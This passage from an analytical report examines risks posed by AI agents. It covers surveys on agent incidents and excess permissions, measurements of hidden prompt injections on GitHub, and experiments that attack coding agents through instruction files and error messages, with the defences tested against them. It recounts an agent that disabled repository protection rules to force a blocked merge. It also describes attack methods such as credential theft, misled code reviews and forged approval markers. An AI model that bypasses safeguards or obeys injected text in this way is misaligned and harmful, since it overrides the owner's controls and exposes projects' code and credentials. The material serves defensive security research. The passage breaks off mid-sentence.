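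Nearly all the survey sponsors sell a remedy. Gravitee cited its own research when it launched its AI Gateway, and the Token Security and Cequence articles about their surveys both end by recommending the company's product. Simko and Dasher (2026) each begin with a survey in which 65% of organisations had trouble with agents, but they recommend conflicting remedies, which makes the commercial interest easier to see. Simko calls identity the only layer of control that works and considers monitoring agents' behaviour the wrong approach. Dasher, writing for Cequence in *Agents Without Guardrails*, argues that identity isn't enough and that companies need to check behaviour while the agent runs.

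Vendor sponsorship is a poor explanation for the differences between the surveys, because vendors paid for the lowest figures as well as the highest. Every sponsor had a reason to prefer broad definitions and high totals. Zenity had as much to gain from a high incident rate as Token Security did, and NeuralTrust, which published the one-in-five figure, also sells security for agents.

### How quickly companies can stop an agent

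EMA also asked how fast organisations could respond when an agent acted out of scope. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 32.2% could detect and contain the action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual intervention. Seven of the 202 organisations, or 3.5%, usually first learned of such behaviour from a customer or partner.

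The Zenity survey also found slow responses, with 58% of organisations taking five hours or longer to detect and respond to an incident. Both results are estimates by the people responsible for responding, and actual times could well be longer. More than a third of EMA's respondents knew of no out-of-scope action at their organisation, so they may never have needed the response they were describing.

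An agent can make a change in seconds, so it can do a lot in a few hours. In the invoicing example, a bad correction could pass its tests and reach customers in less than five hours if nobody had to approve the release. Cleaning up could also be slow, since 46% of EMA's respondents couldn't easily produce a complete record of a given agent's actions over the previous 30 days.

Excess permissions are more harmful when containment is slow. In Cequence's account of the survey, 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the least access their tasks required.

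### Over-privileged AI and the 4.5-fold ratio

Of these surveys, only Teleport's publishes incident rates by how much access AI has. Among organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed, 76% had a confirmed or suspected incident, compared with 17% of those whose AI systems had access suited to the task. The survey's headline figure, 4.5, is the ratio of the two rates.

The report doesn't give the size of either group, but the overall rate of 59% makes it possible to work them out. If *p* is the over-privileged share of the sample, then

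76*p* + 17(1 − *p*) = 59,

so *p* is about 0.71. That means about 146 over-privileged organisations, of which 111 had an incident, and 59 with least privilege, of which 10 did. The ratio depends heavily on those ten. If five more organisations in the smaller group had reported an incident, its rate would have been 25% and the ratio 3.

| | Organisations (estimated) | With an incident (estimated) | Incident rate | 95% range from sampling error |
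|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged AI | 146 | 111 | 76% | 69–82% |
| Least privilege | 59 | 10 | 17% | 9–29% |
| Ratio of the two rates | | | 4.5 | 2.5–8 |

Even for a random sample, the true ratio could be as low as 2.5 or as high as 8. But the difference is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

The survey behind a Teleport (2026) press release counted organisations with at least one confirmed or suspected incident, so a company with a single suspicion counts the same as one with fifty confirmed incidents. The survey didn't measure the number of incidents, although the press release describes the result as "4.5x more security incidents".

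The names of the two groups may also be slightly misleading. Teleport describes asking whether AI had more access than a person would get for the same task, and 70% of respondents said yes (51% "slightly" and 19% "significantly"). Teleport probably used these answers to form the groups, since the incident rates imply a nearly identical share of 71%. But an agent may need more access than any one employee, for example to search every server for a fault, and an agent with exactly an employee's access may still have too much. In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no excess access, which shows how much the answer depends on the question.

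The release's headline states that over-privileged AI systems "drive" the higher incident rate, and Pitts (2026) writes in *2026 Research*, Teleport's article about the survey, that least privilege can reduce incident rates by up to 4.5 times. Both claims treat an association as a cause. Teleport interviewed each organisation once, after any incidents had happened, and the association has at least three other possible explanations.

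One possible explanation is that companies may describe their AI as over-privileged because they had an incident. Suppose an agent deletes a database and investigators find that it never needed permission to delete anything. The company then reports in the interview that its AI is over-privileged. Another company with the same permissions but no incident has had no reason to check them, and describes its AI's access as appropriate. The survey could therefore show a large difference in incident rates between the two groups even if permissions had no effect on the chance of an incident.

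Companies with over-privileged AI may also be larger or use AI more, and so have more opportunities for something to go wrong. Teleport doesn't compare organisations with similar amounts of AI use, but it explains some of its other results in this way. It attributes the high incident rate in financial services to faster adoption. Organisations that were confident in their AI had an incident rate of 72%, against 33% for the rest, and Pitts suggests that the confident ones have deployed more complex agents.

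Detection could distort the ratio in either direction. A company that examines its agents closely will find both excess permissions and incidents, while one that never looks will report neither, which would exaggerate the ratio. But companies that enforce least privilege may also keep better logs and so notice more of their incidents, in which case the real difference would be larger than the survey shows.

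Even so, Teleport's own figures make it hard to dismiss the whole result. Industry alone can't explain the least-privilege group's 17% incident rate, because if only industry mattered, any mix of the seven industries would have a rate between 36% and 84%. Confidence alone can't explain it either, because even the less confident organisations had a rate of 33%.

Suspected incidents also cannot explain the whole difference between the two groups. About 72 organisations had a confirmed incident. At most ten of these can belong to the least-privilege group, so at least 62 were over-privileged. The confirmed rate was therefore at least 42% in the over-privileged group and at most 17% in the least-privilege group, a ratio of at least about 2.5.

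Light AI use could explain part of the gap in incident rates, since a company with one small chatbot counts as a user. Organisations with no AI are too few to explain all of it. If they had no incidents and all the others had a 76% rate, about 46 of the 59 least-privilege organisations would need to have no AI to account for the full gap. But 82% of the sample had deployed at least some supplier-hosted AI, so no more than about 37 organisations in the whole sample had none.

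Permissions are also likely to matter because least privilege can turn some incidents into failed requests, even though it can't prevent an agent's mistakes. The survey therefore reasonably supports restricting agents' access, but a company that does so shouldn't expect its risk to fall by a factor of 4.5. To rule out the possibility that incidents produced the labels, researchers would have to record agents' permissions first and count incidents afterwards.

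## Permissions and hidden instructions measured in working systems

Security companies and AI developers can study records from working systems, such as lists of access tokens, logs of agents' sessions and counts of approved requests. Unlike surveys, these records include access that nobody remembers granting. But a vendor usually has records only from companies that connect its product, and software that labels an action "risky" may be wrong.

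### Tokens and administrator rights

BlueFlag, a security company, examined permissions in the systems that organisations use to develop software. Pogorelec (2026), in *99% of repository access tokens never expire*, reports that 99% of code repository tokens had no expiry date, 84% allowed code changes, and 47% had gone unused for more than 90 days without anyone revoking them. At least 30% of the tokens therefore had all three properties. Anyone who stole one of those could change code with a credential that its owner had probably forgotten.

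The organisations BlueFlag measured are probably its customers, because a vendor can usually inspect accounts this closely only at companies that use or are trying its product. These companies may not be typical. They might be more careful than average, or might have bought the product because they had a problem. BlueFlag also pooled the data across organisations, which gives more weight to those with many tokens.

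The token figures cover every program that connects to a repository, including simple build scripts, so 84% isn't the share of AI agents that can change code. Forgotten credentials are a general problem. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that more than 64% of a set of leaked credentials still worked when retested in January 2026. Agents can also remain in place after they are no longer needed, and Pogorelec's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) says that dormant agents keep their credentials and access.

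BlueFlag reported that agents worked under developers' accounts and service accounts, and that 68% of these accounts had administrator permissions. No software monitored the behaviour of 81% of them. In six out of ten organisations with AI activity, agents used tokens that could copy every repository.

The 68% is a share of accounts, so an administrator who tried an agent once may count as much as a service account that runs one all day. Senior developers may also have been the first to adopt agents, and they are more likely to be administrators. Still, much of the excess access probably comes from people, because the average developer had not used 61% of their permissions, and an agent that works under a developer's account inherits the unused ones.

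BlueFlag also found unapproved agents in 83% of organisations. But most organisations had no list of approved tools, so some agents may count as unapproved only because nobody made a decision about them. That would fit the Cloud Security Alliance survey, in which only 31% of organisations had formally adopted a policy on agents. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a similar result from another vendor, Reco. Reco's figure is a share of tools, while BlueFlag's counts every organisation with at least one unapproved agent.

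There is much less evidence about ticketing systems. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents built in project trackers and customer databases often run on employees' credentials and bypass the usual controls on devices and accounts. This suggests that agents' use of employee accounts is as much a problem in ticketing systems as in code systems.

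### Risky behaviour without an attacker

Session logs show what an agent actually did with its permissions. Pluto Security analyses logs of AI conversations at the companies it monitors, and its software rates the risk of what it finds. Zorz (2026), in *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker*, reports 74,037 findings rated Medium risk or higher in September and October 2026. Of these, 55% were "tool misuse", Pluto's term for cases in which an agent endangers data or systems with tools it had permission to use. Less than 1% were prompt injections that hijacked an agent's goal.

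In one case, a developer asked an agent to merge a change, but the repository's protection rules blocked the merge. The agent turned the rules off, merged the change and turned them back on. No attacker was involved, and the agent had permission for every step. Merge rules give little protection against an agent that has permission to change them.

Sessions that produced code or automations were about three times as likely to be rated risky as other sessions. In September, Pluto's software rated 10.2% of code-writing sessions and 10.6% of sessions that produced automations or agents Medium or higher, compared with 3.2% of sessions with other output, such as documents. This is unsurprising, since an agent that writes code usually has more powerful tools than one that drafts a message.

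These findings are signs of risk, and most may have caused no harm. On 47% of machines with a Critical alert, for example, an agent had deleted a folder and everything in it. Programmers often do this to clear out old build files, and Pluto's researchers hadn't confirmed these cases as attacks.

One per cent of 74,037 is about 740, so even the low figure for prompt injection could mean hundreds of suspected injections in two months. Others may be missing from the count, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction still uses its ordinary tools, and the log may look like tool misuse unless the software recognises the planted text. An agent that gives an attacker a single important password may also do more damage than one that takes many careless shortcuts.

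### How often people let agents act alone

AI developers can directly measure how often users approve an agent's requests, because their own products display them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its requests for permission to take an action. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests they read plans more closely than single commands. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

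Many users also turn off permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking before running shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

Other users write rules that approve certain commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed a program such as Python, which is nearly as broad because Python can run almost any code. The share of users who had effectively approved everything in advance was therefore 48% if these percentages are of all users, or about 24% if they are of users with a rule.

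OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal users of its Codex agent allowed every command beginning with "python". By April 2026, most Codex desktop use within OpenAI, measured in tokens, ran in a mode where a second agent reviews requests in place of the user. The share of sessions may be smaller, because long unattended runs use more tokens.

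Experience seems to make people more permissive with agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more freedom.

Anthropic's figures include people working on their own projects, so they aren't rates for companies. Anthropic also published them to justify making automated review the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, so it had a reason to present human approval as ineffective. In automated review, a classifier, a model trained to recognise dangerous actions, checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. The change also makes "without human approval" a less precise description, because it now covers both agents that another model checks and agents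 that nothing checks.

Pluto's data do cover companies. Among organisations with at least 1,000 agent sessions a month that recorded a permission setting, 94% had at least one session with permission prompts switched off. This sounds alarming, but with so many sessions even a rare practice would produce a high figure. If one session in 350 ran without prompts, and sessions were independent, the chance of at least one among 1,000 would be

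1 − (349/350)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.94.

The 94% therefore means that few heavy users of agents prevent the practice completely, but it doesn't measure how common the practice is within a company.

### Where records and surveys disagree

The records support the surveys' finding that agents often have too much access. In Baron's survey, 74% of respondents agreed that they do, and BlueFlag's figure of 68% for administrator accounts is consistent with this. The records fit much less well with the EMA survey, in which 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. The two samples differ, but an agent rarely needs administrator rights to write code, so many of the EMA respondents were probably wrong.

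Companies also seem to underestimate unapproved use. Only 23% of respondents to the Cybersecurity Insiders survey reported "shadow" use of agents, while BlueFlag's figure for unapproved agents was 83%. The lack of approved-tool lists may explain part of this gap.

Auditing appears less common when people are asked what they do rather than what they can do. In the Illumio survey, 49% of respondents said they could see and audit every action by an agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that 20% logged or audited the agents' actions. Both figures could be right, because a security team may keep logs that developers never look at.

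The results on approval are harder to compare. About a quarter of organisations in the surveys let AI make some unchecked changes to live systems, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions start without permission checks. The similarity is a coincidence, because one figure counts organisations and the other counts sessions. Many of those sessions change only files on a programmer's own computer, and a colleague may still review the code before it is merged. But the 97% approval rate casts doubt on survey answers that treat human approval as a strong safeguard.

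### Hidden text on GitHub

An agent with too many permissions becomes more dangerous if hostile instructions are common in what it reads. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) of the security company Radware searched GitHub for such instructions. They covered about 142.7 million public issues, pull requests and comments, including every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026. They also checked the README files of the two million most popular repositories.

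GitHub doesn't display certain comments on the page, but an agent that receives the raw text can read them. To find instructions hidden this way, Nakibly and Babo first collected every item with hidden text, about 4.9 million. One language model flagged possible instructions to AI, and a stronger model narrowed these to 13,141 items. The researchers then removed 7,890 whose hidden text came entirely from a project's own templates, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. They reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281, or about 16 per million items searched, with or without hidden text.

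| Use of the hidden text | Cases | Share | Main authors | Typical purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 1,519 | 67% | The project's members and bots | Pass tasks and notes between the project's own agents |
| Steering | 374 | 16% | Members and contributors | Set the language or format of an AI reviewer's comments |
| Defence | 345 | 15% | Members and contributors | Keep agents out of sections meant for people, or make them identify themselves |
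| Attack | 43 | 2% | Outsiders, and one account with eleven cases | Steal credentials or misuse the agent |

The researchers defined an attack as text intended to make someone else's agent act against that party's interests. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were meant to steal credentials or other secrets, 16 to use the agent for the attacker's benefit, and 8 to make it give a false verdict, such as passing a report that it should have blocked. In July 2026, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. It contained hidden instructions for the agent that looks for duplicate reports to expose the project's access token.

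Security researchers may have written some of the attacks. Six attacks would have sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that a weakness exists, although criminals can use them too. Most authors did not create an account for the attack. Among the 35 attacks whose author's account still existed, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time.

Four more attacks were in READMEs. They consisted of two texts, each of which appeared in two copies of a repository. One text told visitors' agents to buy a digital token, and the project's own lead developer had added it.

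The overall rate of hidden text for AI rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests between June and September. Text used for coordination accounted for most of this growth, while attacks showed no clear trend. Harmless hidden text could still become a security problem, because anyone who can comment on an issue can imitate a project's markers. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. An agent that accepted a forged marker might let through an unreviewed change. The researchers saw no attack that copied a project's real markers.

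*Indirect prompt injection in the wild* (Khodayari and colleagues, 2026), which Nakibly and Babo cite for comparison, found about 15,300 instances of prompt injection in 1.2 billion web addresses, or 13 per million. People planted them for various reasons, including to disrupt AI systems, manipulate reputations, protect their own content and identify bots. The web count is therefore not a count of attempted thefts, and neither is GitHub's 2,281.

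The methods also differ. The web study searched for thousands of typical phrases, but when Nakibly and Babo tried a similar search on a month of GitHub data, 116 of the 123 candidates were false positives, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection. Such text causes more false positives on a site for programmers than on the web in general, so this result doesn't show that the web count is wrong.

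Their language models made many mistakes too. Of the 1,019 items the models had labelled as attacks before the manual review, only 32 were attacks. That is reason to be cautious about Pluto's automated findings. If its software made errors at the same rate, only about 23 of the 740 suspected injections would be real, though it may be far more accurate.

### Planted text and successful attacks

A planted instruction can do harm only if an agent reads it, the model obeys it and the agent's permissions allow the action. For example, an agent can't leak a token it doesn't have, even if the model obeys an instruction to do so. The GitHub count covers only planted text and doesn't measure whether these conditions were met. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, for instance, removes hidden text from an issue before reading it. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline with simulated tools, one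 small model followed eight and four other models followed none.

The count could also be too low as a measure of danger. It leaves out private repositories, visible instructions, and text in code or in agents' instruction files, and it covers only a small sample of comments. One text can also reach many agents, or the same agent many times. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, some in issues the project had already closed.

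Attacks were concentrated on well-known projects, so the average rate is a poor guide for any particular company. Of the 43 attacks, 19 targeted repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and Google's Gemini CLI alone received four in less than six months. At GitHub's average of about one attack per 3.3 million items, a project with 10,000 new items a year would expect to wait 330 years for one. Nine attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had studied the project's setup first. A company that runs a well-known public project with an agent reading every new issue should expect far more attempts than average.

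## Experiments with prompt injection against coding agents

Experiments can measure how often agents obey hostile text, because the researchers write the text and know which action would count as obeying it. The measured rates range from 0% to almost 100%, depending on the model, the software around it, where the text appears and how many attempts the attacker gets.

### How researchers measure an attack

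An experiment gives an agent an ordinary task, such as reviewing a proposed change, and plants an instruction for some other action in material the agent reads along the way. After each run, the researchers check whether the agent took the planted action and whether it did its job. If they make *N* attempts, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when attempt *i* succeeds and 0 when it fails, the attack success rate is

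ASR = 100 × (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s<sub>N</sub>*) / *N*.

The task success rate has the same form. For *M* ordinary tasks, with *u<sub>j</sub>* equal to 1 when the agent completes task *j*,

TSR = 100 × (*u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *u<sub>M</sub>*) / *M*.

A test of a defence needs both, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0% and is useless.

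The measured success rate of prompt injection depends on the mix of attacks tested. In *LivePI* (2026), text planted in a group chat worked against every model, while text in emails worked in 2% to 20% of cases. A test with a larger share of group-chat attacks would therefore produce a higher rate for the same agents.

The measured success rate also depends on who or what judges the runs. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language model judged 19.6% of attacked runs to be compromised, while programmed checks gave a figure of 15.4%. A programmed check tests for a change in a system, such as a password appearing in a public comment. A language model can recognise subtler failures, but the planted text might mislead it as well as the agent.

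### Coding editors in 2025

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an early large test on coding editors, programs in which a developer and an agent work on the same files. The test framework, AIShellJack, contains 314 planted instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers put each one in a repository instruction file, which tells an agent about a project's conventions and which developers often download from public collections. They then asked the agent to reorganise the project's code and let it run commands without approval.

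| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically by Cursor | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

These figures are for one TypeScript project. Across five projects, the rates for Cursor's automatic setting ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%. Of the two named models, Gemini was more vulnerable in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot, so the editor mattered at least as much as the model.

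The researchers defined success generously. They counted attacks in which the agent ran only part of the expected command, and some of the requested actions, such as listing the computer's settings, do no damage by themselves. Requests to gather information about the system worked 91.1% of the time, compared with 55.6% for requests to send data out. The researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that their software had identified successful attacks with 99.1% accuracy, and that 89.6% of those attacks had run to completion.

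Liu and colleagues ran each test once, on models that are now more than a year old. Several newer models refuse similar requests, but prompt injection through an instruction file still works on many of them.

### Instruction files in live pipelines

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked agents in real build pipelines. For each run, their software creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs an agent in its pipeline and, acting as an outsider, submits a contribution or issue containing planted text. It then checks what the agent did and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for every run.

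They tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, plus Cline, a coding agent that ran on OpenAI's models. All started automatically, with no employee approving the run. The eleven attacks had four kinds of goal:

| Goal | Combinations of attack and agent setup tested | Worked on at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Make a reviewer overlook a security flaw | 6 | 5 |
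| List the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's bill for AI use | 4 | 4 |

Each provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated high severity. The billing attack was the least harmful, at $1.11 in model charges per contribution, but it also worked on models that refused other attacks. The attacker only asks the agent to do a lot of work, which is hard to distinguish from a legitimate request.

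The main finding is that an agent reviewing an outsider's proposed change for safety follows instruction files that the same outsider has added or edited, even though nobody has accepted any of the change into the project. The pipeline copies the proposed version of the repository, including these files, and the agent's software loads them as guidance from the project's owner before the review begins.

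Isbarov and colleagues also placed the same requests in the description of the proposed change, to separate the effect of the file from the effect of the wording. Models have learned to treat descriptions, which anyone can write, as untrusted input. The table leaves out the billing attack.

| Model | Attacks that worked through a description or issue | Attacks that worked through an instruction file |
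|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every injected instruction in descriptions and issues, but seven obeyed those in instruction files. Training had evidently made models warier of outsiders' messages, but it helped little when the surrounding software presented an outsider's text as the owner's. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both routes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, did not, so a company can't assume that a newer model will solve the problem.

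The researchers repeated two attacks against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on GitLab (a rival to GitHub) and Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models and code). Both attacks succeeded in all five runs on each site when delivered through the instruction file. On Hugging Face, credential theft also succeeded every time through the description, although the same text failed on GitHub and GitLab. The researchers suggest that the Hugging Face agent may give the description the same authority as the instruction file, but they didn't test this explanation.

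Every combination on GitHub either worked in all five runs or failed in all five, but five runs is a small sample. The researchers calculated that a combination that failed all five times could still have a true success rate of up to 43%. Ten rewordings of two attacks gave the same results as the originals, so the results for those two probably don't depend on the exact wording.

The setup for Google's agent was also more exposed than the published default, because the researchers changed its trigger to make the pipeline's secrets available when an outsider's contribution started the agent. Google documents this option with a security warning. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the providers, so some of the attacks may no longer work.

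Attacks often had different results in live pipelines than in simulators. Isbarov and colleagues tested 69 cases in live pipelines and ran matching attacks in three well-known simulators, which imitate an agent's tools. Fourteen of the attacks worked in the live pipelines. One simulator, AgentDojo, missed ten of these and wrongly predicted success for eight of the 55 that failed. The other two, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, predicted failure every time and so missed all 14, but they agreed with the live results more often than AgentDojo did because most of the attacks failed.

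The simulators had no credentials left behind by earlier pipeline steps, so an agent that obeyed an instruction to look for credentials found none. They also lacked GitHub's restrictions. One apparently severe attack, which would have moved a release to unreviewed code, worked from the repository owner's account but did not start the agent when an outsider tried it.

### Injection through error messages

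*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks through error messages, which reach an agent while it works, unlike an instruction file, which is in place before it starts. The attacker controls a service that the agent has to use, such as another team's server or a test system. The service can't access the developer's files or passwords, but the agent can. A false explanation of an error can therefore lead the agent to do things on the developer's computer that the attacker can't do directly.

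The researchers built the same small to-do list application in four programming languages and asked an agent to repair a failing test. The application's server answered normally until the agent triggered a particular error, then returned a message with malicious repair advice. The ten attacks included stealing a fake credential, installing an unapproved package and deleting the agent's own activity record. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the action, not if it only described it.

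The experiment covered five models, four programming languages and ten attacks, with 15 trials of each combination, for a total of 3,000. The attacks worked in 2,845 trials, or 94.8%. The attack success rate was lowest against GPT-5.4-mini, at 86.3%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 99.0%. The programming language made almost no difference.

In one part of the study, the researchers kept the malicious text identical and changed only where the agent found it. They always told the agent to look at the relevant material, so the text reached the model every time. Each figure covers three attacks and 45 trials.

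| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document written beforehand | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log of the current failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message in reply to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

A model that ignores an instruction in a document may follow the same instruction in an error message. This makes some sense, since an agent repairing software has to act on error messages, and most of them are genuine. A low attack success rate in a test with planted documents is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent that mainly reads test results would resist injection.

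Commercial coding agents resisted more attacks than the researchers' simple agent did. On the Python version of the application, attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 84.7% of the time in the simple agent and 61.3% in OpenAI's Codex. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 98.0% in the simple agent and 58.7% in Claude Code. Codex and Claude Code both blocked every attempt to loosen a file's permissions or add a new login key, but deleted their activity record in every trial. When Fu and colleagues reworded three of the attacks that had mostly failed, the new versions succeeded 33% to 73% of the time, so some of the products' resistance depended on the wording of the request.

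A hostile service can also make an agent do useless work. In one attack, the service got agents to repeat a failing test 100 times, which raised average token use from about 6,000 to 12 million. A step limit, which the simple agent lacked, would have ended the repetition sooner.

The 94.8% rate applies to companies where an attacker already controls a service that the agent relies on, a much stronger position than an outsider has in *GitInject*. The tests also used a tiny application and models that were smaller or older than the best available in late 2026.

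### What the defences stopped

Isbarov and colleagues tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive in a proposed change and measured how many of five ordinary review tasks the agent could still complete.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Everything |
| Don't save the pipeline's access token to disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Misled reviews, theft of Google's API key, billing |
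| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Misled reviews, billing |
| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files, before the review | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Two attacks through the description, billing |
| Accept only trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | None of the nine |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Everything except the automatic merge |
| First three defences combined | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | One misled review, billing |
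| First three plus trusted authors only | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | None of the nine |

Restricting tools stopped all the credential thefts, because the agent couldn't search for passwords without shell commands. It did not prevent misled reviews, where the harm comes from the agent failing to write a warning, because no tool restriction can make the agent write one.

The author filter got a perfect score partly because all nine attacks chosen for the test came from outsiders. It works by refusing outsiders automated review, so an open-source project that wants outside contributions would have to review them without it. The filter also can't remove a malicious instruction file that somebody merged earlier.

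Advice-only permissions scored worst, but the score understates the protection they gave. They prevented the agent from merging anything by itself, as intended. The attacks still count as successful because the agent disclosed credentials or gave bad advice. Any remaining protection depends on the employee who reads the advice, and an employee who trusts a review that reports no problems may still merge the flawed code.

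The simplest defence was a one-line setting that stops the pipeline from saving its access token where the agent can read it. It didn't cause any ordinary tasks to fail. Removing Markdown files was more effective, but may become less so as providers keep adding new kinds of configuration file. Google's agent, for example, also loads custom commands from another file type, a route that Isbarov and colleagues didn't test.

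There are only five ordinary tasks, so a single failure lowers the task success rate by 20 percentage points. The table is therefore better evidence of which attacks a defence can stop than of how much it would interfere with daily work.

Defences inside the prompt worked less well in *CARI*. When the prompt included a general warning that error messages might contain unsafe instructions, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 still succeeded 94.7% of the time, and those on GPT-5.4-mini 66.0%. A detailed policy listing forbidden kinds of action cut the rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of legitimate requests for similar actions. The policy judged actions by type, and the same type of action, such as installing a package, can be an attack or an ordinary repair.

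Filters that search for injected instructions can reduce task success just as much. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes one that lowered the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero. The filter also reduced the model's task success rate from 89.5% to 54.4%, and attacks still worked 8.2% of the time when a program revised them in response to failures.

### Rates for the strongest models

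AI developers publish some success rates for prompt injection in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks released with a model. Anthropic's are unusually detailed. It published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attacks on the model in a restricted coding environment failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model controlled a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

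| Model | Setting | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Coding | 1 | Off | 0.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Coding | 200 | Off | 17.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen control | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen control | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen control | 200 | On | 57.1% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* and are for the model's standard mode. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, the rates were 0.3% and 10.0%.

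Later models improved most outside coding. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports a single-attempt attack success rate of 0.43% against Claude Mythos Preview in screen control. In a web browser, one of 148 attacks on Mythos Preview worked without safeguards and none worked with them. Safeguards cut the browser attack success rate against Opus 4.6 from 80.4% to 7.4%.

Digital Applied (2026) reports attack success rates in coding of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, using attacks that adapt over 200 attempts per scenario. How reassuring these rates are depends on whether they are shares of attempts or of scenarios, and on whether safeguards were on. The attacks in the Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 system cards may have differed in strength, so the 2.09% doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 4.8 was weaker than Opus 4.6.

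The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, across 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Mythos 5.2 in November, discussed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

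Independent tests are less encouraging because they use different attacks. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares malicious goals unrelated to the user's task with goals close to the task that would make the result incorrect. In one set of simulated tasks, unrelated goals succeeded on the first attempt in 0.8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7% for Opus 5. Goals close to the task succeeded in 13.7% and 3.4%. When goals close to the task would cause harm and not just an incorrect result, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.4%. Models are evidently much better at detecting a strange request than a wrong detail in an expected one.

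### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the chance of the next, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

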